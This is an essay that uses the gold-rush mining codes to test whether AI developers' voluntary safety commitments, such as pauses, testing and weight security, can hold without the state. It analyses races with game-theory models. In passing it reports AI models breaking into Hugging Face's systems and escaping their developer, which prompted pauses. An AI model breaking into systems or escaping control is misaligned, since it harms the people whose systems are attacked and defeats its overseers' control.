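The federal government can stop an AI developer without a new law. In June 2026 it suspended Claude Fable 5 through an export-control order, within three weeks of the model's launch. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries and foreign nationals. The government's decision to use them doesn't have to depend on whether a developer has kept its promises.

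LawAI, a legal research institute, wrote that the Fable incident showed the need to address the national security risks of advanced AI in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". It opposed the Great American AI Act as drafted, but said a similar bill with narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The suspension did not keep this class of model unavailable for long, and by November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a successor, Fable 5.2, as one of the two best models.

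The threat of such an order may make developers more careful in general, but it does much less to make them keep any particular promise, because they can't tell whether keeping it will protect them. A miner at Kelsey, by contrast, knew he could lose his claim if he didn't work it for five days.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a more serious problem for the view that commitments need a state behind them. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from defence work.

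Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

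The government presents the designation as protection against an unreliable supplier, but in practice it penalised Anthropic for insisting on its own limits. Anthropic kept them despite the penalty, so here a voluntary commitment held against pressure from the state. The case is weaker evidence about pauses, because Anthropic risked government business by keeping its limits but could still train new models as fast as its rivals.

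## Why the miners' rules held, and whether the reasons apply to AI developers

Miners kept their rules before any state backed them, so state backing can't fully explain why the rules held. Economists and legal historians have offered four other explanations. Each depends on a condition, such as equal strength or shared values, that AI developers may or may not meet.

### Umbeck's armed equals

In a 1981 book, Umbeck argued that the miners' rules divided the ground as fighting would have, so the miners didn't need to fight. The title of his article from the same year, *Might Makes Rights* (Umbeck, 1981), sums up the idea. According to McDowell's summary of the book, in a chapter of Cole and Ostrom, a miner could spend the day digging or fighting for more ground, and a bigger claim was worth fighting for only while the extra gold made up for the lost digging time.

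Suppose a miner earns $20 a day, and seizing another foot of ground from a neighbour would take a quarter of a day. The foot is worth fighting for only if it will yield more than $5. If the neighbours are equally strong and make the same calculation, they will all end up with claims of about the same size. They can avoid the fighting by writing that size into a code.

The same reasoning explains why majorities won. Nearly every miner carried a gun, and Umbeck assumes that they were about equally able to shoot each other. If so, the larger side would win any battle, and the smaller side might as well accept the majority's vote. In all of the nearly 200 codes he collected, miners had settled the provisions by majority vote. On one crowded river bar, miners without claims outnumbered the claim holders and voted to cut every claim to forty feet. A miner who was there recalled that the holders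 "were powerless to resist".

Kimbrough (2011) points out in *Invasion, Self-Defense and Third-Party Enforcement* that the theory also implies smaller claims on richer ground. Kelsey's code fits this, since it allowed smaller claims in a newly discovered ravine than on ground miners had already worked.

Umbeck wouldn't expect miners to fight if everybody could foresee the result, so critics don't refute his theory by pointing out that American miners hardly ever fought each other over claims. McDowell makes the better objection that a miner may die in a gunfight, and nobody can weigh a life against a quarter of a day's digging, so the theory can't really predict how large a claim will be. The theory also has little to do with the reasons miners gave for their rules, which were that claims gave everyone an equal chance and kept a few rich men from taking over the diggings.

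### Zerbe and Anderson's shared ideas of fairness

Zerbe and Anderson (2001), in *Culture and Fairness in the Development of Institutions*, argue that earlier accounts were incomplete because they ignored culture. Many rules would have worked in the goldfields, as long as everybody followed the same one. In that situation, people tend to settle on whatever stands out, which economists call a focal point. Suppose two strangers can win £100 if they separately write down the same way to split it. Both will probably write down half each.

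American miners arrived with shared beliefs and experience that helped them agree on rules. They believed in equality, respect for property, and rewards that matched a person's work. They also knew how to hold a meeting, elect officers and choose a jury. Newcomers could accept a code they had not helped write because they thought its rules were fair and that a majority was entitled to make them.

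*Cooperation when N is large* (Stewart, 2009) supports part of this with miners' letters, diaries and memoirs. In its model, miners have to divide their labour between mining and upholding the rules. Norms of cooperation helped even large groups act together, but they helped less in big camps and where a miner's labour produced more.

McDowell objects that fairness is too vague to pick out one set of rules. People in the eastern states thought their property law was fair, and it let an owner buy any amount of land and leave it idle, which was nearly the opposite of what the miners chose.

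The requirement to work a claim may have come from New Spain rather than the United States. In their chapter of Cole and Ostrom, Clay and Wright cite an 1867 treatise by Gregory Yale, a lawyer, who traced it to New Spain's mining ordinances. Mexicans were a minority at the early meetings, but they had more experience of mining than most of the newcomers. This doesn't refute Zerbe and Anderson, because a rule that experienced miners already know makes a good focal point. But it suggests that miners could agree on a rule because it was familiar, whether or not it expressed values they had grown up with.

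### McDowell's claim holders who stand their ground

McDowell's explanation requires less agreement about what is fair. In *Real Property, Spontaneous Order, and Norms in the Gold Mines* (2004), McDowell tests Robert Sugden's theory that people will often follow a rule simply to avoid a confrontation. A miner stays out of an occupied hole because its holder will object, and an argument would waste time for both of them, or worse. He only has to reasonably expect that holders will stand up for their rights under the local code, even if he has no conscience and doesn't fear what the camp will think. When miners disagreed about the code, they went to arbitrators and accepted the decision without enforcement.

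McDowell's later chapter in Cole and Ostrom adds evidence from other countries:

- **Brazil, 1980s.** Miners in the Amazon who had no machinery held claims about five metres square. A holder could lose a claim by not working it, but it was very rare for anyone to seize one that was in use.
- **Benin, 1990s.** After a gold discovery in 1993, a mine shaft belonged to whoever had started it, but only while that person went on mining there. Other shaft owners and team leaders settled disputes.
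- **Papua New Guinea, 1988.** About eight thousand people reached Mount Kare within five months of the news leaking out. Most had had little contact with a market economy, and they dug in holes six to ten feet square.

These miners weren't copying California and had no American upbringing to draw on, so McDowell concludes that geology produces this kind of claim. Where gold lies near the surface and anyone can dig it up with simple tools, people end up with small claims that they hold for as long as they work them.

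McDowell acknowledges that the evidence has limits. Scholars have studied very few of the hundreds of gold rushes of the past century, and there is no good record of the rules at Mount Kare. The geology also doesn't always produce the same rules, since gold mining in ancient Egypt was a royal monopoly.

A harder problem for McDowell's explanation is that American miners in California drove Native American, Spanish-speaking and Chinese miners off the goldfields and stole their claims. McDowell treats this as an exception, but the expelled miners presumably wanted to defend their ground as much as anyone else did. They didn't have enough people on their side. A holder's objection deterred intruders only if there was some strength behind it, so McDowell's explanation has to be combined with either Umbeck's, which relies on guns, or Zerbe and Anderson's, which relies on shared culture.

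### Clay and Wright's race for a few rich deposits

Clay and Wright doubt that claims were secure, and they attribute the insecurity to the search for a few rich deposits. Miners without claims could vote at meetings, and they were unlikely to support a code that let the first arrivals keep a whole district. McDowell suggests that claim holders accepted rules that made idle ground easy to take because they could imagine themselves jumping a claim as easily as holding one. Under such rules, order meant only that ground changed hands peacefully.

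Clay and Wright illustrate the argument with a simple game. In its equilibrium, where no miner gains by changing course alone, miners jump claims and third parties do not help. Kimbrough explains that this happens because miners are racing to find a few rich deposits.

An example with invented numbers shows why miners might accept such an arrangement. Suppose one claim in fifty is worth $5,000 and the rest are worth $50, so an untested claim is worth $149 on average. If a rule that opens idle claims to anyone gives a miner a one-in-ten chance of losing that claim while away, it costs the miner about $15 on average. But if the rule also lets the miner try two untested claims that other people would have kept idle, the miner gains $298 on average, less the labour of digging. The miner also has little reason to help a stranger drive off a jumper, because doing so takes time and protects ground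 that the miner might want next week.

If every claim were worth the same $149, a miner would have much less reason to search for another and would care more about keeping the one he had. Kimbrough tested this by simulating 2,000 miners on a grid of 2,500 claims. The miners differed in whether they would invade claims, defend their own, and take sides in other miners' disputes. Those who ran out of money left, and their replacements tended to copy the behaviour that was common among the rest. When the gold was spread evenly, the simulated miners invaded less and defended their own claims more than when it was spread as unevenly as in California.

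Few of the simulated miners took sides in other people's disputes, no matter how the gold was spread. That result partly reflects the design, which made miners give something up to take sides and gave them no direct reward for it. The simulation can help check Clay and Wright's logic, but it isn't evidence of what real miners did.

The main objection to Clay and Wright is still Umbeck's evidence of how much miners spent on their claims. Clay and Wright also concede that nobody can recover the politics of the early meetings in any detail, so their account of the meetings is partly guesswork. The codes show that the balance moved both ways. In December 1850, miners at Gold Mountain, in Nevada County, could hold a claim until April without working it or even leaving tools there. A revised code in 1851 required them to record their claims by October or forfeit them.

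These explanations conflict less than their authors suggest. McDowell's is probably the best account of why miners didn't take a hole that someone else was working, because it needs the fewest assumptions and fits the most countries. Clay and Wright better explain why a miner lost that protection when he stopped working the hole. Culture may explain why Californian miners wrote their rules down and Brazilian miners didn't.

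### What each explanation would require of AI developers

Umbeck's explanation applies only when the parties can hurt each other about equally. Developers can hire away each other's staff and undercut each other's prices, but none can force another to stop training a model, and the six signatories of the September 2026 accord can't outvote a seventh company. If their agreements work as Umbeck thought the miners' did, they will contain only what each company could have got without an agreement. Such an agreement might last for years because it requires so little of them. The accord may be partly like this, since some of its steps were not new.

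Developers come closer to meeting Zerbe and Anderson's condition. Their safety frameworks have similar contents, several of them belong to the same industry association, and the accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly. But they have no rule as clear as a ten-foot claim, which miners could check with a tape measure. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, came to opposite conclusions in August 2026 about whether they needed to pause. Stewart's findings are also discouraging, because if norms had less effect in camps where labour was more productive, they may also have less effect as frontier models become more valuable.

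McDowell's explanation applies only if somebody loses from a breach and is ready to object. Hugging Face was in that position when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and it told OpenAI. But if a developer skips testing whether its model can help with biological weapons, nobody has been hurt yet, and the people who might be hurt don't know they are the ones at risk. A competitor that ran its own tests has a reason to complain, because it is losing customers to a company that moved faster, but it may find it easier to skip its next round of tests too.

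Clay and Wright's account suggests that competitors will accept a rule that lets the race continue. Miners agreed to limits on how much ground they could hold, but not on how fast they could dig. The accord meets this condition because developers can keep training models while auditors examine their controls. A pause commitment fails it, since its purpose is to stop a company from racing.

### Rules that protect their makers and rules that protect others

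The biggest difference between the two cases is who benefits from following the rules. Miners who upheld the code protected their own claims, because the same rules kept their neighbours out. A developer that spends three months testing a model for help with biological weapons mostly protects people outside the company. The company gets some benefit, but it pays the whole cost of the testing.

The codes did little for people outside the diggings. Clay and Wright list the 18 most common provisions in the 52 codes from 1850 to 1852, and none protects a farmer or a town downstream. This is weak evidence by itself, because hydraulic mining, which did great environmental damage, only took off in the late 1850s.

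The rule of one claim per miner is better evidence, because it mainly benefited people who had no claim yet. A miner who was doing well and wanted a second claim had a strong incentive to evade it. According to McDowell's chapter in Cole and Ostrom, miners pretended to sell claims to one another or registered them in the names of partners who didn't exist. To prevent this, the code at Warren Hill required a sworn statement that any absent partners were real. In 1853 James Carson, a miner, complained that most camps now let people buy as many claims as they liked, so newcomers found the ground taken and had to work for wages. McDowell concludes that the one-claim rule was the only part of the system that cheating and manipulation significantly eroded.

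Some of this evasion was harmless. An employer might put a second claim in a hired man's name, and the man was often happy to take $6 a day instead of gambling on the claim. Nobody managed to buy up a whole district. But the rule failed where it required successful miners to hold back for the sake of others, as a pause commitment requires of a leading developer.

The requirement to work a claim also helped latecomers at the holder's expense, but it lasted, probably because it rewarded the people who enforced it. Anyone who found an idle claim could take it. The one-claim rule sometimes rewarded enforcers too. Pringle Shaw and a partner decided to jump a claim because its holder was well known to have three or four in the district, and they were fairly confident that other miners would back them. A miner who held an extra claim through an invented partner was harder to expose.

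A rule that protects other people can therefore last if somebody can tell when others break it and profits from invoking it. AI commitments rarely offer such a reward, because someone who proves that a developer skipped a test gets neither the developer's model nor its customers.

### Which commitments should last longest

If this reasoning is right, a commitment should last longer when more of its benefit goes to the developer that keeps it. The table applies this to four common commitments.

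| Commitment | Who gains most | What it costs the developer | How well it should last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | The developer, up to a point | Money and some convenience | Best |
| Testing models | The developer, for faults that customers would notice; the public, for dangers to strangers | Days or months before release | Well for quick tests, badly for slow ones |
| Sharing incident reports | Other developers and the public | Embarrassment and legal risk | Only while others share too |
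| Pausing | Mostly the public | Its position in the race | Worst |

A thief who copies a model's weights gets for almost nothing what the developer spent a fortune to make. The developer would therefore protect them even without a promise, but only until more security costs it more than a theft would. Keeping out the most capable state hackers requires security well beyond that point and mostly benefits the public. Anthropic treated such strict requirements this way in February 2026, when it decided that it couldn't commit to them on its own. The companies' low scores for weight security in the study by Wang and colleagues don't contradict the ranking, because the study counted only what companies disclosed.

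An incident report helps every other developer avoid the same mistake, but it may also give evidence to people who want to sue the company that wrote it. Developers could make private sharing self-enforcing by sending reports only to companies that send their own. This wouldn't work for published reports, which companies can read without sharing theirs.

OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 both followed escapes by its own models, which gave it selfish reasons to stop, so they aren't exceptions to the last row. Four leading developers weakened a different promise, to stop at a danger threshold whatever their rivals did. That fits the ranking, but it is weak evidence because the outcome was known before the ranking was made. A fairer test would come if developers had to cut their safety budgets. If the ranking is right, they would give up public incident reports before basic security for their weights.

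### If one company's disaster would hurt them all

Defenders of voluntary commitments can reply that developers also protect themselves when they protect the public, because a disaster at one company would bring lawsuits, harsher laws and public distrust on the whole industry.

Suppose each of six developers could spend $10 million a year on a safeguard that prevents an average of $50 million a year in harm from accidents. Of this harm, $5 million would fall on the developer responsible, $2 million on each of its five rivals, and $35 million on the public. No developer would adopt the safeguard alone just to save itself $5 million. But if all six adopt it, each avoids $5 million of harm from its own accidents and $10 million from its rivals', and comes out $5 million ahead.

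The reply is therefore right that developers can have a selfish reason to agree on a rule that mostly benefits the public, but that doesn't mean they will keep it. A developer that secretly drops the safeguard while the other five maintain theirs saves $10 million and suffers only $5 million of extra harm, so the agreement holds only if the others are likely to notice and respond. If the safeguard cost $20 million, the six wouldn't agree to it, even though each developer's safeguard would prevent $50 million of harm.

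The result depends on how much of the harm falls on the industry itself. That share is probably large for an accident that everyone can see and trace to a particular model, like the attack on Hugging Face. It is smaller if nobody can tell which model, if any, helped someone build a weapon. Rivals might even gain from an accident if frightened customers switched to them, though OpenAI's customers mostly stayed.

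The largest disasters are different again, because they could destroy the developers along with everyone else. A company that thought its next model was likely to cause such a disaster wouldn't need a promise to stop. The difficult case is a company that puts the chance at one in a thousand and expects a less careful rival to build the same model a few months later. It would bear all the losses from pausing, and by its own estimate pausing would barely reduce the danger.

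## How competition and the number of developers affect restraint

A company that pauses prevents a larger share of the danger if it has one rival than if it has ten. A larger group also has more trouble keeping an agreement to hold back, because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit and can take from more people by cheating. Economists first worked this out for shared resources such as fisheries, and Umbeck applied it to gold.

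### How miners compete the rent away

Umbeck's account of rent dissipation, which follows a theory by the economist Steven Cheung, concerns how much labour people will put into a fixed amount of gold-bearing land. Each unit of labour produces less gold as more labour is added.

Suppose *L* units of labour on a piece of ground produce an average of 20 − *L* ounces of gold each, and each unit could earn the equivalent of 4 ounces elsewhere. The rent, meaning the gold left after subtracting what the labour could earn elsewhere, is then *L* × (16 − *L*). A sole owner gets the most rent by using 8 units, which produce 12 ounces each, or 96 in total. After paying 32 in wages, the owner keeps 64.

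Now suppose nobody can keep anyone else off the ground. The first miner is using 8 units of labour when a second arrives, who gains most by adding 4. This lowers the first miner's yield, so he cuts back to 6. The second then increases his labour to 5, and they keep adjusting until each uses 5⅓ units. Together they earn a rent of about 57 ounces, 7 less than the sole owner did.

More miners come as long as any rent is left. They stop coming at 16 units of labour, when the average yield has fallen to 4 ounces, mining pays no better than other work, and the rent is zero. The miners now use twice as much labour as the owner did but produce only 64 ounces, a third less gold than the owner produced.

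If the number of miners is fixed at *n* and each chooses his own effort, their total rent is 256*n*/(*n* + 1)², or about 57 ounces for two miners, 31 for six and 12 for twenty. Six miners acting independently together earn about half of what a sole owner would.

In Cheung's theory, the only waste is too much labour. Umbeck notes that if people can adjust anything besides labour, they can dissipate rent in endless other ways, such as the spying and hurried digging of 1848.

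### How much the future has to matter

The miners in this example would all be better off if they limited their total labour to the 8 units a sole owner would use and split it equally. Suppose they agree to do this, and to return to competing permanently if anyone uses more than their share. The table shows what each miner would earn, in ounces per period.

| Users | Each earns while all comply | A cheat earns once | Each earns after a breach | Lowest value of next period's income, relative to today's, at which the agreement holds |
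|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.0 | 36.0 | 28.4 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 10.7 | 21.8 | 5.2 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 17.6 | 0.6 | 0.85 |

With six users, a cheat gains 11.1 ounces once and then loses 5.4 ounces in every later period. If an ounce next period is worth *d* ounces today, the later losses are worth 5.4 × *d*/(1 − *d*) ounces today. They outweigh the gain if *d* is at least 0.67. For *n* users, the threshold is (*n* + 1)²/((*n* + 1)² + 4*n*).

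A period here is the time the others take to notice a breach and respond. If they respond within a week, next period's income is worth almost as much as this period's, and even twenty users could keep the agreement. If one of six users can cheat for two periods instead of one before the others respond, the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.82.

Developers value future income less if they expect the race to end. Suppose they value next year's income at 95% of this year's, but think there is a 30% chance each year that the race will end and the agreement will become worthless. Next year's income is then worth 0.95 × 0.7, or 66.5%, of this year's. Under these assumptions, a group of two developers could take about a year and a half to respond to a breach, a group of six just under a year, and a group of twenty about five months.

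If everybody knows exactly when the race will end, the agreement can collapse immediately. Nobody has anything to lose by cheating in the last period, so everyone will cheat then. That means nobody has anything to lose by cheating in the period before it either, and so on back to the present.

One decisive prize also weakens the agreement, because a developer that breaks it may win something the others can't take back. If the first company to build a very powerful model would dominate the industry for decades, its rivals' threat to race harder afterwards wouldn't deter it from cheating.

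The exact thresholds depend on the example's simple numbers and would differ for another resource. They show only that an agreement could last. The users still have to reach it and trust one another to keep it.

### Group size in the laboratory

The same mathematics describes firms that each choose how much to produce. Each firm's output lowers the price for all of them, just as each miner's labour lowered the yield. Economists call this Cournot competition. They call restraint in it collusion, because customers pay more when firms produce less.

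In the market experiments reported in *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004), firms held back more on average in markets of two than in markets of four, and more of the two-firm markets were collusive. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, later studies have mostly found the same. Fonseca and colleagues (2018) found that firms held back more when their number fell from six to four, and more again when it fell from four to two. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found more collusion with two firms than with three, although the difference was not significant among participants who were managers.

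These comparisons come from experiments in which participants could not communicate. The six signatories of the September 2026 accord have agreed to meet regularly, so they may show more restraint than the participants did. But the experiments suggest that six is already a fairly large group to maintain it.

More recently, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants compete in an idealised AI race and analysed the later choices of 338 participants. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round.

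The experimenters expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous move. People were much more likely to play unsafely if their opponent had just done so.

This finding came from an analysis the experimenters had not planned, so it needs to be replicated. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. Players who were ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but the effect was barely significant in one of the two fullest statistical models and not significant in the other.

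The experiment suggests that one developer's breach could encourage another, even when both face a high risk of a setback. It can't show whether a larger group would do worse. Its risks also fell only on the player who took them, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but language models make the decisions. Their choices were more extreme and less varied than people's, so they don't reliably predict what six boards of directors would do.

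### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a one-off race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus care, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the care the team took, and otherwise causes a disaster.

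The danger also depends on how widely skill varies among teams, because a team gains little from cutting corners if skill mostly decides the race. It depends on enmity too, which ranges from 0, if a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success would be as bad for the team as a disaster.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. In the bitter race, skill varies from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1. In the milder race, skill varies from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5.

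| What each team knows | Bitter race, two teams | Bitter race, six teams | Milder race, two teams | Milder race, six teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 71% | 3% | 2% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 72% | 10% | 25% |

More teams usually mean more danger. A team that doesn't know any team's skill, including its own, has a one-in-six chance of winning against five others, so its carelessness affects the outcome only one time in six. If every team's skill is public, the leader takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, and that lead tends to be smaller when there are more teams.

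The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the strongest of six teams is unlikely to be weak, so the chance of disaster falls from 3% to 2%.

The teams are always safest when they know nothing about any team's skill, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about capabilities can be hazardous, which complicates the case for more openness between developers.

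But these teams act only once, so they can't reward or punish each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They wrote it after Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for developers to "pace the frontier", or slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention.

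In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's models are more capable than safety research can handle, a disaster may happen that ends both firms' profits for good. The firms race when this danger is low. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. At levels in between, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

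One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples falls in this middle range. Two firms that start level each earn about 16% more if both pace than if both race. But if a firm with a small lead slows down to let its rival catch up, and the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. As in the gold example, the threat to race forever after a breach can keep both firms to the slower pace.

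Secrecy weakens that threat. If safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if firms can't hide their progress for too long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside a company could reduce the time it takes rivals to find out.

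The two models give different results on openness mainly because they differ in what a company can do with the information. Learning that a rival is close gives a company a reason to take less care over safety if the race is nearly over, but lets it respond to a breach if the race has years to run. Frontier developers release one AI system after another, so the second model probably describes them better for now. That could change if they came to think that the next system would decide the race.

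Fudenberg and Koh's result covers only two firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also models a race between just two players, which it assumes are identical, but it acknowledges that private companies and smaller states might take part too.

### Adding more developers to the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) varies the number of developers in a model and applies the results to the September 2026 accord. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable.

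Developers in this model go too fast because each bears only part of the danger it creates and because arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. With three developers, one that is a year ahead of the other two wins the prize 55% of the time.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
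| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One common rule sets everyone's pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. He then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that three developers would spend 50% of their computing power on capability. If the chance of catastrophe in a three-way race is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4%.

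The table also assumes total danger at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are. If each developer instead adds its own danger, developers may slow down as more join. In Gan's calculations, the total risk still rises with each extra developer, from one to five.

The prize and the shared danger make each other worse, so it is hard to say which does more to speed up the race. Gan averages two ways of dividing the extra risk from racing between them, and attributes 65% of it to the prize in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case.

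If only one of three developers slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut their capability research from 50% of their computing to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a little over a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. This is somewhat encouraging for a developer that fears its rivals would only speed up, but the result depends on the size of the prize. If the prize were small enough, rivals would speed up in response to a slight slowdown.

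Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to go slowly wouldn't hold, because each developer would gain by speeding up. But developers in Gan's model choose one pace for the whole race, so they can't respond to a breach later. The conclusion is therefore stronger for a short race than for a long one.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. They also find that if the industry's total resources are fixed, having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

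In the simple example, open access to gold doesn't lead to losses like this, because miners can do something else and stop coming when the rent reaches zero. A developer that leaves the AI race is still exposed to a disaster caused by the companies that stay, so leaving protects it much less than it protects a miner.

### Why larger camps could make rules

Umbeck's history seems to support the opposite view. He thinks miners generally made codes once there were enough of them to keep outsiders off their ground. If guarding a gulch takes 30 hours a week, each miner's share falls from six hours with five miners to 36 minutes with fifty.

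Large numbers were less of a problem for these miners because their codes limited the size of a claim but not how hard a miner could dig it. In a camp of fifty, each miner worked a separate claim, like the sole user in the gold example.

Sharing worked in 1848 among the few partners at a cradle, who could watch each other, but larger groups had more trouble with it. Umbeck quotes an account of the river bars on the Middle Fork of the American River, where at least 1,500 men worked in the summer of 1850. They first worked on shares, paid out daily so that anyone who had been drunk or absent got nothing. This caused dissatisfaction, and they switched to claims fifteen feet wide.

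An owner who charged for access could also have limited the number of miners. In the gold example, a charge of half the output would hold labour at 12 units instead of 16 and bring the owner 48 ounces. John Sutter and James Marshall, whom Sutter had hired to build the sawmill, asked nearby miners for up to half their gold, but they had no recognised title to the land. They later lowered the charge to a third. In the summer of 1848 a party from Oregon refused to pay, and Sutter and Marshall then stopped charging.

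AI developers have no equivalent of a miner's claim. They are racing to build general models instead of specialising in separate fields such as medicine and programming, and dividing up customers wouldn't confine a disaster to the company that caused it. A pause commitment is closer to working on shares, because everyone has to hold back from the same thing. Bringing more companies into the accord would leave fewer competitors outside it, but would also add members that might cheat.

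Gan describes an arrangement, similar to miners sharing a cradle, in which every developer publishes its capability research immediately. None could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, developers would probably publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they published. Gan's model also covers only the danger of losing control of AI, and publishing everything could make deliberate misuse easier.

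### What the race costs developers and the public

The leading AI developers are spending heavily. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in that quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but an operating loss of $567 million. It had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so by that measure it spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned.

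These figures don't prove that developers are dissipating rent. The sole owner in the gold example still hired 8 units of labour, and only the labour beyond that was wasted. Somebody who owned every leading developer would still build data centres and might lose money for years. But this owner probably wouldn't train several similar models at once, or pay extra to get computing power a few months sooner.

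Anthropic mainly blamed its loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which could mean it was paying extra to move quickly. But its revenue had grown by about 47% since the previous quarter, so it may have needed more computing power to serve its customers. The accounts alone can't show which explanation is right.

Some of the profit that developers lose goes to other people, including customers if competition lowers prices. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Better technology would have caused some of that fall even without competition, but a developer without rivals would have had less reason to pass the savings on.

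Suppliers also gain from a rush. In May 1848, Samuel Brannan, who co-owned a store near the diggings, walked through San Francisco waving a bottle of gold dust and shouting about gold from the American River. Umbeck thinks the store explains why Brannan announced a discovery that most miners would have wanted to keep quiet. Nvidia has a similar interest because it sells chips to AI developers. It signed the September 2026 accord, but a slower race could reduce its sales even if the slowdown made the developers more profitable.

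A developer's profits or losses don't show whether it has cut its safety tests short. Release dates give some indirect evidence. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released its fourth model in seven weeks, which left little time for testing between releases, though closely related models may not each need a full set of new tests.

Anthropic's February statement that laboratory studies couldn't keep pace with new models is better evidence. A developer in that position can complete every test it promised and still not know how dangerous its newest model is.

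If developers agreed to sell less, they would earn more, but the public might be no safer. An agreement to test more could make the public safer even while the race continued. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing used for safety from 5% to 25% at all three developers reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The developers also respond by racing faster, increasing the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%. Gan therefore expects that the accord's audits could reduce the danger but would not slow the race.

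Reducing the number of developers would have mixed effects too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can make society better off in some circumstances, and a single developer could finish its tests without fearing a rival. But the sole owner in the gold example held back only to earn more, and a single AI developer might also be careful only where that was profitable. Even Gan's common rule sets the pace that is best for the developers. That calculation does not include the benefits of better models to customers or the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so the best pace for the public could be faster or slower.

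## What happens when outsiders arrive

Those calculations mostly assume that the same few developers stay in the race throughout. The mining camps never had such a fixed group, because newcomers who hadn't agreed to the rules kept arriving. Sometimes the newcomers got ground on new terms, sometimes they ignored the old rule until it collapsed, and sometimes the miners already there drove them away.

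### Newcomers in the goldfields

Umbeck found only one California district where outsiders outnumbered claim holders, the river bar whose miners voted to cut every claim to forty feet. The first miners there had taken large claims that covered the whole bar. Then news of a rich strike drew a crowd. After the vote, the miners listed everyone by date of arrival and let people choose claims in that order until the ground ran out, which left many without a claim.

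The first miners lost some of their ground, but they chose first, so presumably they all kept a claim. The crowd had also voted for the new limit, so it had some reason to respect the first miners' smaller claims. Custom changed in a similar way around Nevada City. The first party into a ravine generally had it to itself until the population grew, and then a meeting gave each miner a claim thirty feet square.

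Umbeck may describe only one case because outsiders rarely overwhelmed a district, as miners tended to organise once there were enough of them to keep others off. Another possible reason is that few records survive from 1849.

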